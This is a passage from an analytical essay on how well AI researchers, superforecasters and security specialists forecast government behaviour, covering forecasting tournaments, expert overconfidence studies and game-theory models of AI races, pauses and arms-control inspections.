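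The questions that the institute has scored from the 2022 tournament cover AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. None concerns AI law or an agreement to limit AI, so the results can't show how well AI specialists forecast AI policy.

Results from 2022 hint that forecasting skill doesn't transfer easily between fields. Most superforecasters proved themselves on world politics, and that year they forecast AI benchmarks less accurately than people who worked on AI. This fits Ballantyne's doubts about carrying a skill into another field. It would be surprising if skill transferred easily from AI to policy, but superforecasters aren't policy specialists, and nobody has tested how well AI specialists forecast policy by comparison.

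#### Laws and export controls

Most forecasts of AI policy are poor tests of skill. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* asked whether the US federal government would enact legislation that substantively regulated AI, or authorised its regulation, before 1 January 2026. About three weeks before the deadline, the crowd put the probability at 1%. Congress passed no general AI law in 2025, so the forecast was very probably right, and if so its Brier score is 0.0001. But by then anyone who followed the news could have done as well, so a forecast from the start of 2025 would be much better evidence of skill.

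The RAND Forecasting Initiative also asked whether the United States would introduce new or expanded export controls on AI chips, cloud computing or the weights of AI models (the numbers that training produces). Two weeks before the question closed, the crowd put the chance at 9%. A forecast made that late again shows little about foresight. Both figures are also for the whole crowd, so we can't use them to compare people who know AI with people who know US politics.

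#### A restriction that didn't count

In a LEAP survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the order did not settle the question, because Anthropic had already released both models.

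Forecasters who expected early action could fairly say that they had understood the government's mood. But those who expected later action had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product and not its release, and the order fits that argument too. Some of the difference between forecasting AI and forecasting governments comes from how clearly the question can be written. An Olympiad medal is easy to recognise, but a government can do roughly what someone predicted in a form that the question excludes.

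#### International agreements

The forecast closest to the central issue comes from Sentinel, a team that watches for global catastrophes. In February 2026 it estimated a 6.6% chance that an AI body resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency, and including the United States and China, would exist or be agreed on in a treaty by 2029. Individual forecasts ranged from 4% to 10%.

This suggests that someone who assumes high compliance first has to explain how the two governments would reach an agreement. But it isn't an estimate of q, the chance that rivals would comply with a pause, because two governments could create an agency and then cheat, or keep to a simple agreement without one. The question is also still open.

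Security specialists have worked with forecasters before. *Future Indices*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, used crowd forecasts to judge which of several scenarios for technology and US-China tensions the world was heading towards by 2025. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) brought together a security institute and the forecasting platform Metaculus. These projects combine different kinds of knowledge, as Ballantyne recommends, but they were meant to inform policy, not to find out which profession forecasts better. Since 2025 has passed, someone could now score the CSET forecasts.

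LEAP is better placed to make the comparison. Its 76 computer scientists and 119 policy members already answer the same questions, and one of its recent surveys covered security and geopolitics. It plans to continue until 2028. If the institute publishes accuracy scores by profession for questions about governments, those scores will be the first direct evidence. They will cover people who work on AI policy, but not diplomats or arms inspectors.

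## How well security and international-relations specialists forecast

Since the 1980s, researchers have scored forecasts about governments made by specialists in politics and security. The results are relevant to the complaint about the 2023 pause letter because, if AI researchers should defer to people who study states and wars, those people ought to predict states' actions better than a well-read outsider can.

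### Tetlock's experts

In 1984 the psychologist Philip Tetlock was the most junior member of a National Research Council committee on American-Soviet relations. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he heard renowned specialists make confident predictions that contradicted one another, and saw that counterarguments did not change their minds. To test how accurate such predictions were, he collected forecasts from 284 experts with an average of more than 12 years' experience in their specialities, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

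Most questions offered three outcomes, and the experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. Jason Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives two typical examples: whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain at the next election, and whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. By 2003 Tetlock had 82,361 forecasts, according to a 2007 review of his book in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. The Long Now Foundation (2007) gives 28,000, probably because it counts each question once rather than counting each of its three outcomes.

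As the economist John Kay summarises the results, Tetlock's experts did slightly better than random guessing and worse than simple rules that extended past trends. Tetlock also tested undergraduates who had read a one-page summary of each issue, and well-informed non-specialists, whom he called dilettantes. The dilettantes did much better than the undergraduates, but the experts had little advantage over the dilettantes.

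Tetlock's results suggest that an AI researcher who reads carefully about China might forecast its politics about as well as a China scholar. That weakens the case for AI researchers deferring to policy specialists on rivals and governments. But many of Tetlock's dilettantes were experts on some other region or subject in politics. He didn't test machine-learning engineers, who may lack the practice in thinking about governments that these dilettantes had.

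People have also exaggerated how badly the experts did. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) complain that reviewers of Tetlock's 2005 book were too eager to expose false expertise. They restate its finding more carefully, saying that specialists struggled to beat "trespassers from other fields", as well as forecasts based on past frequencies for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

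#### Foxes and hedgehogs

The experts' style of reasoning predicted their accuracy better than their credentials did. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place them on a scale between hedgehogs and foxes, terms he took from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain events with one big idea, while foxes draw on many small ones and change their minds more readily. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the best foxes' forecasts explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7%. Formal statistical models did better than both.

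Foxes forecast better inside their own speciality than outside it, but hedgehogs did worse inside theirs, especially over longer periods, perhaps because their knowledge gave them more arguments for a theory they already held. Kay adds that more famous experts made worse forecasts.

These findings complicate Goldman's advice to notice which expert can rebut every point. A hedgehog with a theory about China's ambitions will have an answer to everything, while a fox will concede some points and sound less sure. A legislator may therefore get a worse forecast by inviting the most frequently quoted China scholar to testify than by inviting a less famous one who hesitates.

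### Forecasts over 25 years

A small side project of Tetlock's gives critics of AI researchers better support. In 1988 and 1997 he asked people to forecast slow changes in world politics over 5, 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 he and his colleagues could score the answers. The questions included which countries would openly declare that they had nuclear weapons and back it up with a test, and which would lose territory through secession or have their borders changed by force or negotiation.

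The specialists clearly did better on nuclear weapons. Their average Brier score was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for everyone else, and they also beat a rule that used the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known at the time. Their warnings were also more reliable. When specialists gave a country a better than even chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

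On borders, expertise made no detectable difference. Specialists on secession and boundary disputes scored 0.097 and the others 0.092.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise helps where specialists understand causes that last, such as what a country needs to enrich uranium. The nuclear result is therefore especially relevant to a pause, because forecasting whether a state will build a dangerous technology requires knowledge of both the engineering and the state's politics. The specialists in the study had spent much of their careers on nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation, so many probably knew something about both.

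The evidence is thin, though. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 counted as proliferation specialists, and 11 of the 34 in 1997. Only three countries on the list went on to test nuclear weapons: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and his colleagues warn against sweeping conclusions and admit that they chose questions that gave forecasters a fair chance.

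### The intelligence tournament

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, funded a much larger test. To get better forecasts of world events, it chose five teams from universities and industry to compete, according to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*. The intelligence agencies picked more than 200 questions, on subjects such as oil prices, clashes between China and Japan, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. The official measure was the Brier score, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014).

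Tetlock helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the project's claim that it beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The project's most accurate volunteers became the first superforecasters.

#### Did amateurs beat analysts with secrets?

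The tournament is best known for the claim that these amateurs beat professional analysts who had access to classified information. The columnist David Ignatius wrote in the *Washington Post* in November 2013 that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average analyst who could read intercepted messages. Many people have since repeated the figure as fact.

The main evidence is a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his colleagues. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, report that Goldstein's team compared the two groups on 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, a classified market in which analysts traded on outcomes. They note that fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when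 Ignatius published his column, so he can't have taken his figure from the finished study.

The winning method in Goldstein's study combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, so the result doesn't show that superforecasters beat analysts. The method gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and certain psychological profiles, and then moved the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100%. The analysts' forecasts weren't adjusted in these ways. Goldstein's team picked this method after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it.

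*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review from a research consultancy, concludes that volunteers and analysts did about equally well when both used prediction markets. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Much of the volunteers' well-known advantage over analysts may therefore come from better ways of combining forecasts, though nobody has measured how much.

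The analysts' market is also an imperfect test of expertise. One reader of the review, who had co-written a paper on forecasting in government, pointed out that analysts might have been trading outside their specialties. A specialist on the Horn of Africa, for example, might have been trading on the price of the rouble, perhaps as a break from work. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, adds that the analysts had volunteered to take part, and that people who write official reports face more pressure to answer for what they say.

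Even so, the result gives little reason to trust analysts more because they can read classified material. People without security clearances forecast about as well as people with them. Gordin found something similar in forecasts of the Soviet bomb made in the 1940s, when people with the most access to secrets made some of the worst predictions.

#### Missing records

A novice usually can't check an analyst's record. Friedman and Zeckhauser complain in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the US intelligence agencies don't systematically score their own estimates, so the public judges them by a few notorious failures. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) find that between 2010 and 2020 the agencies sponsored two ways of pooling forecasts but struggled to work them into their reports.

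The reports are also hard for outsiders to score because analysts tend to write "likely" rather than "70%". Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, had readers turn such phrases into probabilities. The readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the same reports could look good or bad depending on who interpreted them. Reading the reports didn't make the readers' own forecasts more accurate on average.

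### Overconfidence among national security officials

Tetlock said in an interview that the major finding of his 2005 book was that political experts are seriously overconfident (Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*). Most of his experts were not decision-makers. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, a group closer to power than Tetlock's experts.

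Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, worked with four institutions that train such people: the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. Between 2015 and 2023 they gave his survey to 19 groups of students as part of their courses. About three-quarters of the participants were serving officers, many at around the rank of colonel. In most groups more than 90% took part, so the sample wasn't limited to people who like forecasting.

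Each participant estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements about military, economic and political affairs was true. Most statements were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A few were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Friedman collected 63,130 estimates, including about 2,500 forecasts.

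#### How far off they were

When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong on more than a quarter of the statements.

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280. They would have scored 0.250 by answering 50% to every question, and 68% did worse than that. About one in six did worse than they could have expected to do by picking probabilities at random. Friedman says the officials could tell which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. He calculates that 96% would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

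The officials did no better than members of the public. When they gave a 95% chance, they were right 62% of the time. The 775 people recruited online who took the same survey as one War College group were right 55% of the time when they gave a 95% chance, but the two groups were equally accurate when they gave an 80% chance. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project were right 85% of the time when they gave a 95% chance. But the volunteers answered different questions in a tournament that rewarded accuracy, so the gap between them and the officials may be due as much to the setting as to the people.

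The officials were also too ready to believe whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked half of one sample how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions of this kind, they added up to 110% on average, and the total was above 100% for 244 of them.

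Officials often express probabilities in words instead of numbers, so Friedman tested whether the percentages had confused them. He had some participants choose from a list of standard phrases used by US intelligence. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Participants were more overconfident in their forecasts than on the factual questions, though this may be because the forecasts were harder.

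#### Two minutes of training

In some groups, Friedman gave a random half of the participants a short text before they began. In it, he told them that earlier participants had been overconfident, showed them a chart of the errors, and explained that almost everyone would have done better by being less certain. They spent an average of two minutes reading it.

The 689 people who saw the text had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who didn't. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. The improvement was large for two minutes of training, but the trained officials would still have scored better by answering 50% every time. Each person took the survey only once, so the study didn't test whether the effect lasted.

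#### What the survey measured

The survey recorded quick intuitions, whereas an official advising a minister would read reports, consult colleagues and take more than a minute or so. Friedman accepts this but argues that first impressions still matter, because people revise them too little and often have to decide under pressure. He cites the Bush administration's assumption that the US military could easily stabilise Iraq after the invasion.

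Studies of analysts' real work have more mixed results. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found the analysts underconfident. Another study of 199 American intelligence judgements on nuclear proliferation found heavy overconfidence at first, followed by improvement. Review by colleagues and the fear of being wrong in writing may correct overconfidence, or even turn it into underconfidence.

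The officials were also answering outside their specialities much of the time. A naval officer who guesses wrong about Boko Haram may still judge naval questions well. So the study is strong evidence that security officials overrate what they know, but weak evidence of how well specialists judge their own subject. It also doesn't compare the officials with AI researchers, who might have done just as badly.

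### Scholars before the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's massing of more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine in the winter of 2021–22 tested how well international-relations scholars forecast. For *Snap Poll 16*, part of the long-running Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) series, Peterson, Tierney and Powers (2022) tried to contact every international-relations scholar at an American university or college. They received 362 responses between 16 December and 27 January, according to Common Dreams (2023).

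In the poll, 56% of respondents said Russia would use military force in the next year against Ukrainian forces, or in parts of Ukraine where it wasn't already operating. Another 20% said it wouldn't, and 24% didn't know. Russia launched a full-scale invasion on 24 February, less than a month after the poll closed.

A clear majority of those who gave an answer were therefore right, while other observers insisted that Russia was bluffing. But a yes was more likely to prove right because a limited operation in the east would also have counted. The scholars gave no probabilities, so we can't calculate a Brier score or tell a confident yes from a hesitant one.

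The scholars don't seem to have done better than the public. In *Daily Survey* (2022), a poll of 1,000 American adults from 24 to 26 January, 62% thought it very or fairly likely that Russia would invade Ukraine within two years, and 13% thought it unlikely. The two polls aren't strictly comparable, because the public was asked about a longer period and most of its answers came after weeks of further warnings.

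Iraq reflects better on the scholars. TRIP's *Snap Poll 1* later described an "overwhelming consensus" among them that the 2003 invasion was a bad idea and would make the United States less secure. This isn't a scored forecast, and people easily remember doubting a war that went badly. If the account is accurate, though, scholars and officials in the same field reached opposite conclusions.

Social scientists in general have also struggled to forecast better than simple rules. In 2023 the Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of researchers, published the results of tournaments in which teams of social scientists forecast monthly trends in areas such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and prejudice. On average the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined guesses of members of the public. Teams did better when they had expertise in the subject,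 and when they used simple models and past data. Few of the questions concerned foreign policy, so the results are weaker evidence about how well diplomats forecast than about how well social scientists do.

### What forecasting scores leave out

Defenders of policy specialists can reply that prediction isn't their main job. A negotiator is useful because she knows which ministry will object, what a clause meant in the last treaty and how an inspection could go ahead without exposing military secrets. In the formula for the value of a pause, q is the chance that rivals comply. A negotiator can estimate q, but she may also be able to raise it by designing an agreement that is easier to check, a skill that forecasting tournaments don't score. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban, for example, left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

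Specialists may also be better at deciding what to ask, since someone who doesn't know how export controls or inspections work would probably write worse questions about them. But framing questions is a separate skill, and we shouldn't assume that specialists have it. Specialists wrote the TRIP question on Ukraine, and it missed the possibility that mattered most, a full-scale invasion.

This reply justifies giving specialists a large part in drafting an agreement, but not believing them when they predict that China would break it. That prediction is a forecast, and someone who says that forecasting scores miss what specialists are good at can't also claim special authority for the specialists' forecasts.

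#### Unprecedented events

Most forecasting tournament questions close within a year or so and resemble past events. An agreement between two nuclear powers to stop training AI models would be new, so success at predicting elections may not help much in forecasting it. This weakens every claim to expertise, including the specialists', because they learn about governments from past cases and there are very few relevant ones.

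Tetlock and his colleagues show that a good record on rare disasters can mislead, because forecasters who dismiss them score better until one happens. In 1997 their proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11%, while other people put it at 18%. There was no nuclear war, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others.

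If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98 and one who gave it 10% gets 0.81, so the two look almost equally bad. Tetlock and his colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such cases, which is the negative of the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The first forecaster then gets 4.6 and the second 2.3, so the more dismissive forecast receives twice the penalty. The same problem affects AI researchers and superforecasters who give low estimates of the danger from AI, since years without a catastrophe will make all their forecasts look accurate.

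#### Using a specialist's estimate

The finding about overconfidence probably carries over to AI policy best, because it has appeared among academics, officials and the public, and across many subjects. Suppose a security specialist gives only a 10% chance that China would comply with a pause. Suppose also, as in one of the earlier invented examples, that a pause with full compliance would remove 0.08 of risk, a pause without compliance would add 0.02, and delay would do harm equivalent to 0.01 of risk. The pause then has an expected net value of −0.020. But statements that Friedman's officials rated at 10% were true 32% of the time, and if the chance of compliance were 32%, the pause's expected net value would be +0.002.

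This correction comes from quick answers to mostly factual questions, so a China scholar who has studied the matter for months may need a smaller one or none. But it shows how much can depend on a specialist's confidence when the break-even point is 30%. A legislator could also use Friedman's test for false positives, asking some specialists for the chance that China would keep the agreement and others for the chance that it would break it. If the two averages add up to 110%, the wording of the questions affected the answers.

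The small advantage of specialists over educated outsiders is harder to apply to the AI debate. Tetlock's outsiders mostly knew politics, unlike most AI researchers, and none of these studies tested how well AI researchers forecast what states will do. Specialists did have a real advantage in forecasting nuclear proliferation, the topic closest to a pause. But they could study decades of cases in which countries built the bomb, tried to build it or gave up. Nobody has a comparable set of cases of governments deciding whether to limit AI.

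## What game-theory models of an AI race show and what they assume

There are no past cases of governments limiting AI, so economists, political scientists and philosophers have built mathematical models of how rivals would behave. The models use game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. They show which facts would affect whether China kept to a pause, but they can't forecast whether it would.

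### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to pause AI development or to race. In each cell below, the first number is the value of the result to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

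If country B pauses, country A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 3 by pausing. Promises don't help, because each country would rather race even if it were certain the other would pause. They will pause only if something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating.

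The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A wants to do whatever B does. If A thinks B will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 1 + 3q on average and racing is worth 2 + q, so A should pause if q is above 0.5. Two countries that trust each other to pause can both do so without penalties, but two that don't will both race, and neither will want to stop alone.

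Whether a self-interested America has reason to pause depends on which payoff table describes AI. Suppose a China scholar puts the chance of a Chinese pause at 90%. That estimate is enough to justify an American pause in the stag hunt, but it gives America no reason to pause in the prisoner's dilemma. The break-even formula for a pause assumes something like a stag hunt, since it treats a pause as worthwhile if rivals are likely enough to comply.

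*Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that people who want to race usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind, and it disputes their view. It argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest because it raises the risk of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race. The order of the payoffs alone determines which game the countries are playing, so the argument depends on whether a country would rather race alone or pause together with the others.

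The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that a race can start as a plain competition and turn into a stag hunt as the technology grows more dangerous. In their model, two firms improve a technology until they decide to stop, and each advance by the leader risks a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits for good. Two evenly matched firms keep going as long as the percentage gain in each one's profits exceeds the percentage chance of disaster. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose another month of work raises a firm's profits by 3%. If it carries a 2% chance of disaster, the firm continues even if its rival stops. If the chance is 4%, the race is a stag hunt, in which each firm would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

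Fudenberg and Koh quote two heads of AI companies who seem to think they are already in a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such statements are weak evidence of what the companies want, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe that it would stop if they did.

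### A race in which teams cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race, which later researchers have extended. The teams in the model choose only how careful to be and can't agree to pause.

Each of n teams picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Each also has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

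A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

#### The case in which nobody knows anyone's capability

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This is plausible because a laboratory can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard advanced AI is to build. All the teams then face the same choice, and we can look for a safety level s that no team would want to change if all the others had chosen it. At that level, each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

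Now let one team lower its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its score rises by ε, and its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning gives it s on average, while a rival's win gives it s(1 − e), so winning instead of a rival is worth the difference, se. The team therefore gains

ε · se / μ

But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. That costs it

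ε / n

If the gain is larger than the cost, teams will cut safety further, and if it is smaller they will add some back. They stop when the two are equal, which happens at

s = μ / (ne)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − s, which gives these results when μ is 1:

| | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 50% | 0% |
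| **Five teams** | 80% | 50% |

The figure for two hostile teams is easy to check. When e is 1, a team's average payoff is its safety level multiplied by its chance of winning. Against a rival who chooses a safety level of 0.5, a team gets 0.250 by also choosing 0.5, 0.238 by choosing 0.4 and 0.243 by choosing 0.6. Neither team can do better by moving away from 0.5, and at that level half of the races end in disaster.

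The table gives as much reason to consult diplomats as engineers. In the model, two teams can eliminate the risk without an agreement or an inspector if they become less hostile to each other's success. But the percentages aren't forecasts. Armstrong and his co-authors assume that a team gives up exactly one unit of capability for each unit of safety, and that any team can achieve complete safety if it gives up enough capability. The result is also very sensitive to μ, which measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. If μ is 2 instead of 1, two hostile teams take no risk.

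#### When more information makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everybody's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **μ = 2, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **μ = 1, e = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

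In this model, the race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak, so a win by a weak team is dangerous, but that happens only when the other teams are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners if the next team is close behind, however strong both are. Making capabilities public is therefore more dangerous than keeping them secret when teams are very hostile and capability matters a lot, but it can be safer when teams are less hostile and capability matters less.

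In the model, the harmful information is about who is ahead, and the teams have no agreement that an inspector could check. The model is therefore not an argument against inspections to verify a pause, but it may be one against publishing every test result that shows how close a rival has come.

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck by adding a quantity called decisiveness. If one state leads by d, its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50.

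They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to bring victory, and that publicity is riskier than secrecy only in highly decisive races. In an example with high enmity, publicity becomes riskier once m rises above about 6. Below that, a state that sees its rival close behind has less to gain from cutting corners, since luck may decide the race anyway.

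Their historical evidence is only suggestive. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had built 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and his co-authors think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this race. But the Air Force had an interest in believing the Soviet force was large, as it had in predicting an early Soviet bomb. Their model does not account for people distorting estimates to suit their budgets.

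### Safer technology and riskier choices

A pause would mainly be useful for making AI safer, but some of that benefit could disappear once countries start deploying again. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Extra power improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the winner and the loser alike.

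In one example, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version of the AI has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states always deploy it. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. An engineer who reduced the chance of disaster from 21% to 16% would therefore make each deployment safer but the race more dangerous, because both states would now take a risk they had been avoiding.

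Stafford and colleagues find that the direct benefit of safety work eventually outweighs this effect. Once a technology is safe enough that states would deploy it anyway, every further improvement lowers the total risk. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner because they are willing to deploy more dangerous versions. The result is therefore no reason to give up on alignment research, and it matters least between bitter rivals, who worry people most. But it means that r, the risk that a pause removes, depends on how governments behave after the pause as well as on what researchers learn during it.

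The risk also depends on the size of the gap between the rivals. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A hostile laggard that is closer to the leader will gamble to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. American policy that keeps China behind could therefore lower or raise the risk, depending on how far behind and how hostile China is.

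Countries might also end a race by making a trade. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, show that a laggard can sometimes agree not to pursue one technology if the leader shares other discoveries. Both sides keep the bargain because it leaves each of them better off.

### Why countries refuse inspections

Arms control is rare, even though arming is expensive and rivals could often reach a similar result by negotiating. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is incomplete, because a country can prove it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who can see everything also see military secrets.

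In their model, one country might secretly build a weapon and another monitors it. Leaving out the discount for delay, the first country will keep the agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] · S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, G is what the new weapon would gain the country and k is the cost of the effort. S is the reward for compliance that it loses if the other side finds out, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that hasn't yet succeeded.

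This example uses invented values of 0.1 for λ, 10 for S and 1 for k. To deter cheating, monitoring has to catch at least 44% of unfinished efforts if the weapon would gain the country 60, and 89% if it would gain 100. If every inspection able to catch more than 60% would also show the other side where to aim its missiles, the country will accept an agreement on the weaker weapon but refuse one on the stronger.

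Coe and Vaynman find that an agreement would always be possible if inspections exposed nothing except cheating, however tempting it was to cheat. Mutual distrust alone therefore doesn't rule out a treaty. Someone who says China can't be trusted still has to explain why monitoring couldn't replace trust.

Their main case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government did this because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow it. The obstruction helped convince American officials that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. By contrast, the great powers limited large warships between the world wars, which spies could count without inspections.

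Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three sets of cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. This shows that the races were important, but it doesn't show that the problem of secrets caused all of that arming, because domestic politics or a wish for superiority may have prevented some of the agreements. Coe and Vaynman argue that these other causes usually mattered less.

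Their theory predicts that countries can limit things that are large, few, slow to make and unlike civilian goods. Warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons, and the production of nuclear material is easier to limit than its assembly into bombs. This fits Zvi's view that training is the best stage of AI development to restrict. But a data centre that trains a model may also run military software, and inspectors might learn about both. AI's many civilian uses add another difficulty. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that countries that want to limit a military technology don't want to lose its valuable civilian uses.

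#### How quickly cheating comes to light

The speed of detection matters as well as its thoroughness. Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm sees at once when the other stops, and then both stop by the point where the danger outweighs the extra profit. If firms learn of each other's stopping too slowly, a firm that stops alone falls behind while the danger continues, so it can be rational for both to race until disaster strikes. If they learn of it faster, they always stop eventually, but each would prefer the other to stop first.

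Trust has a similar effect. If each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be a fanatic who will never stop, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race until disaster, and faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever.

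In this model, a firm that stops can never start again. Governments can end a pause whenever they like, which should make pausing first less frightening but also makes a rival's pause less reassuring.

### Recent models with opposite answers

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a ban on developing superintelligence can be in a country's own interest. Their model of a leader and a laggard has four possible results: both countries pause, both race, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it, or they face a stag hunt, in which each does best to pause only if the other does too. The result depends on how far ahead the leader is, the value of winning, the harm from losing control of the AI, and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

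They concede that the conditions for a ban currently look limited, but think growing fear of AI is improving them. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban. These are reasons to check the paper's assumptions, but not to ignore its result.

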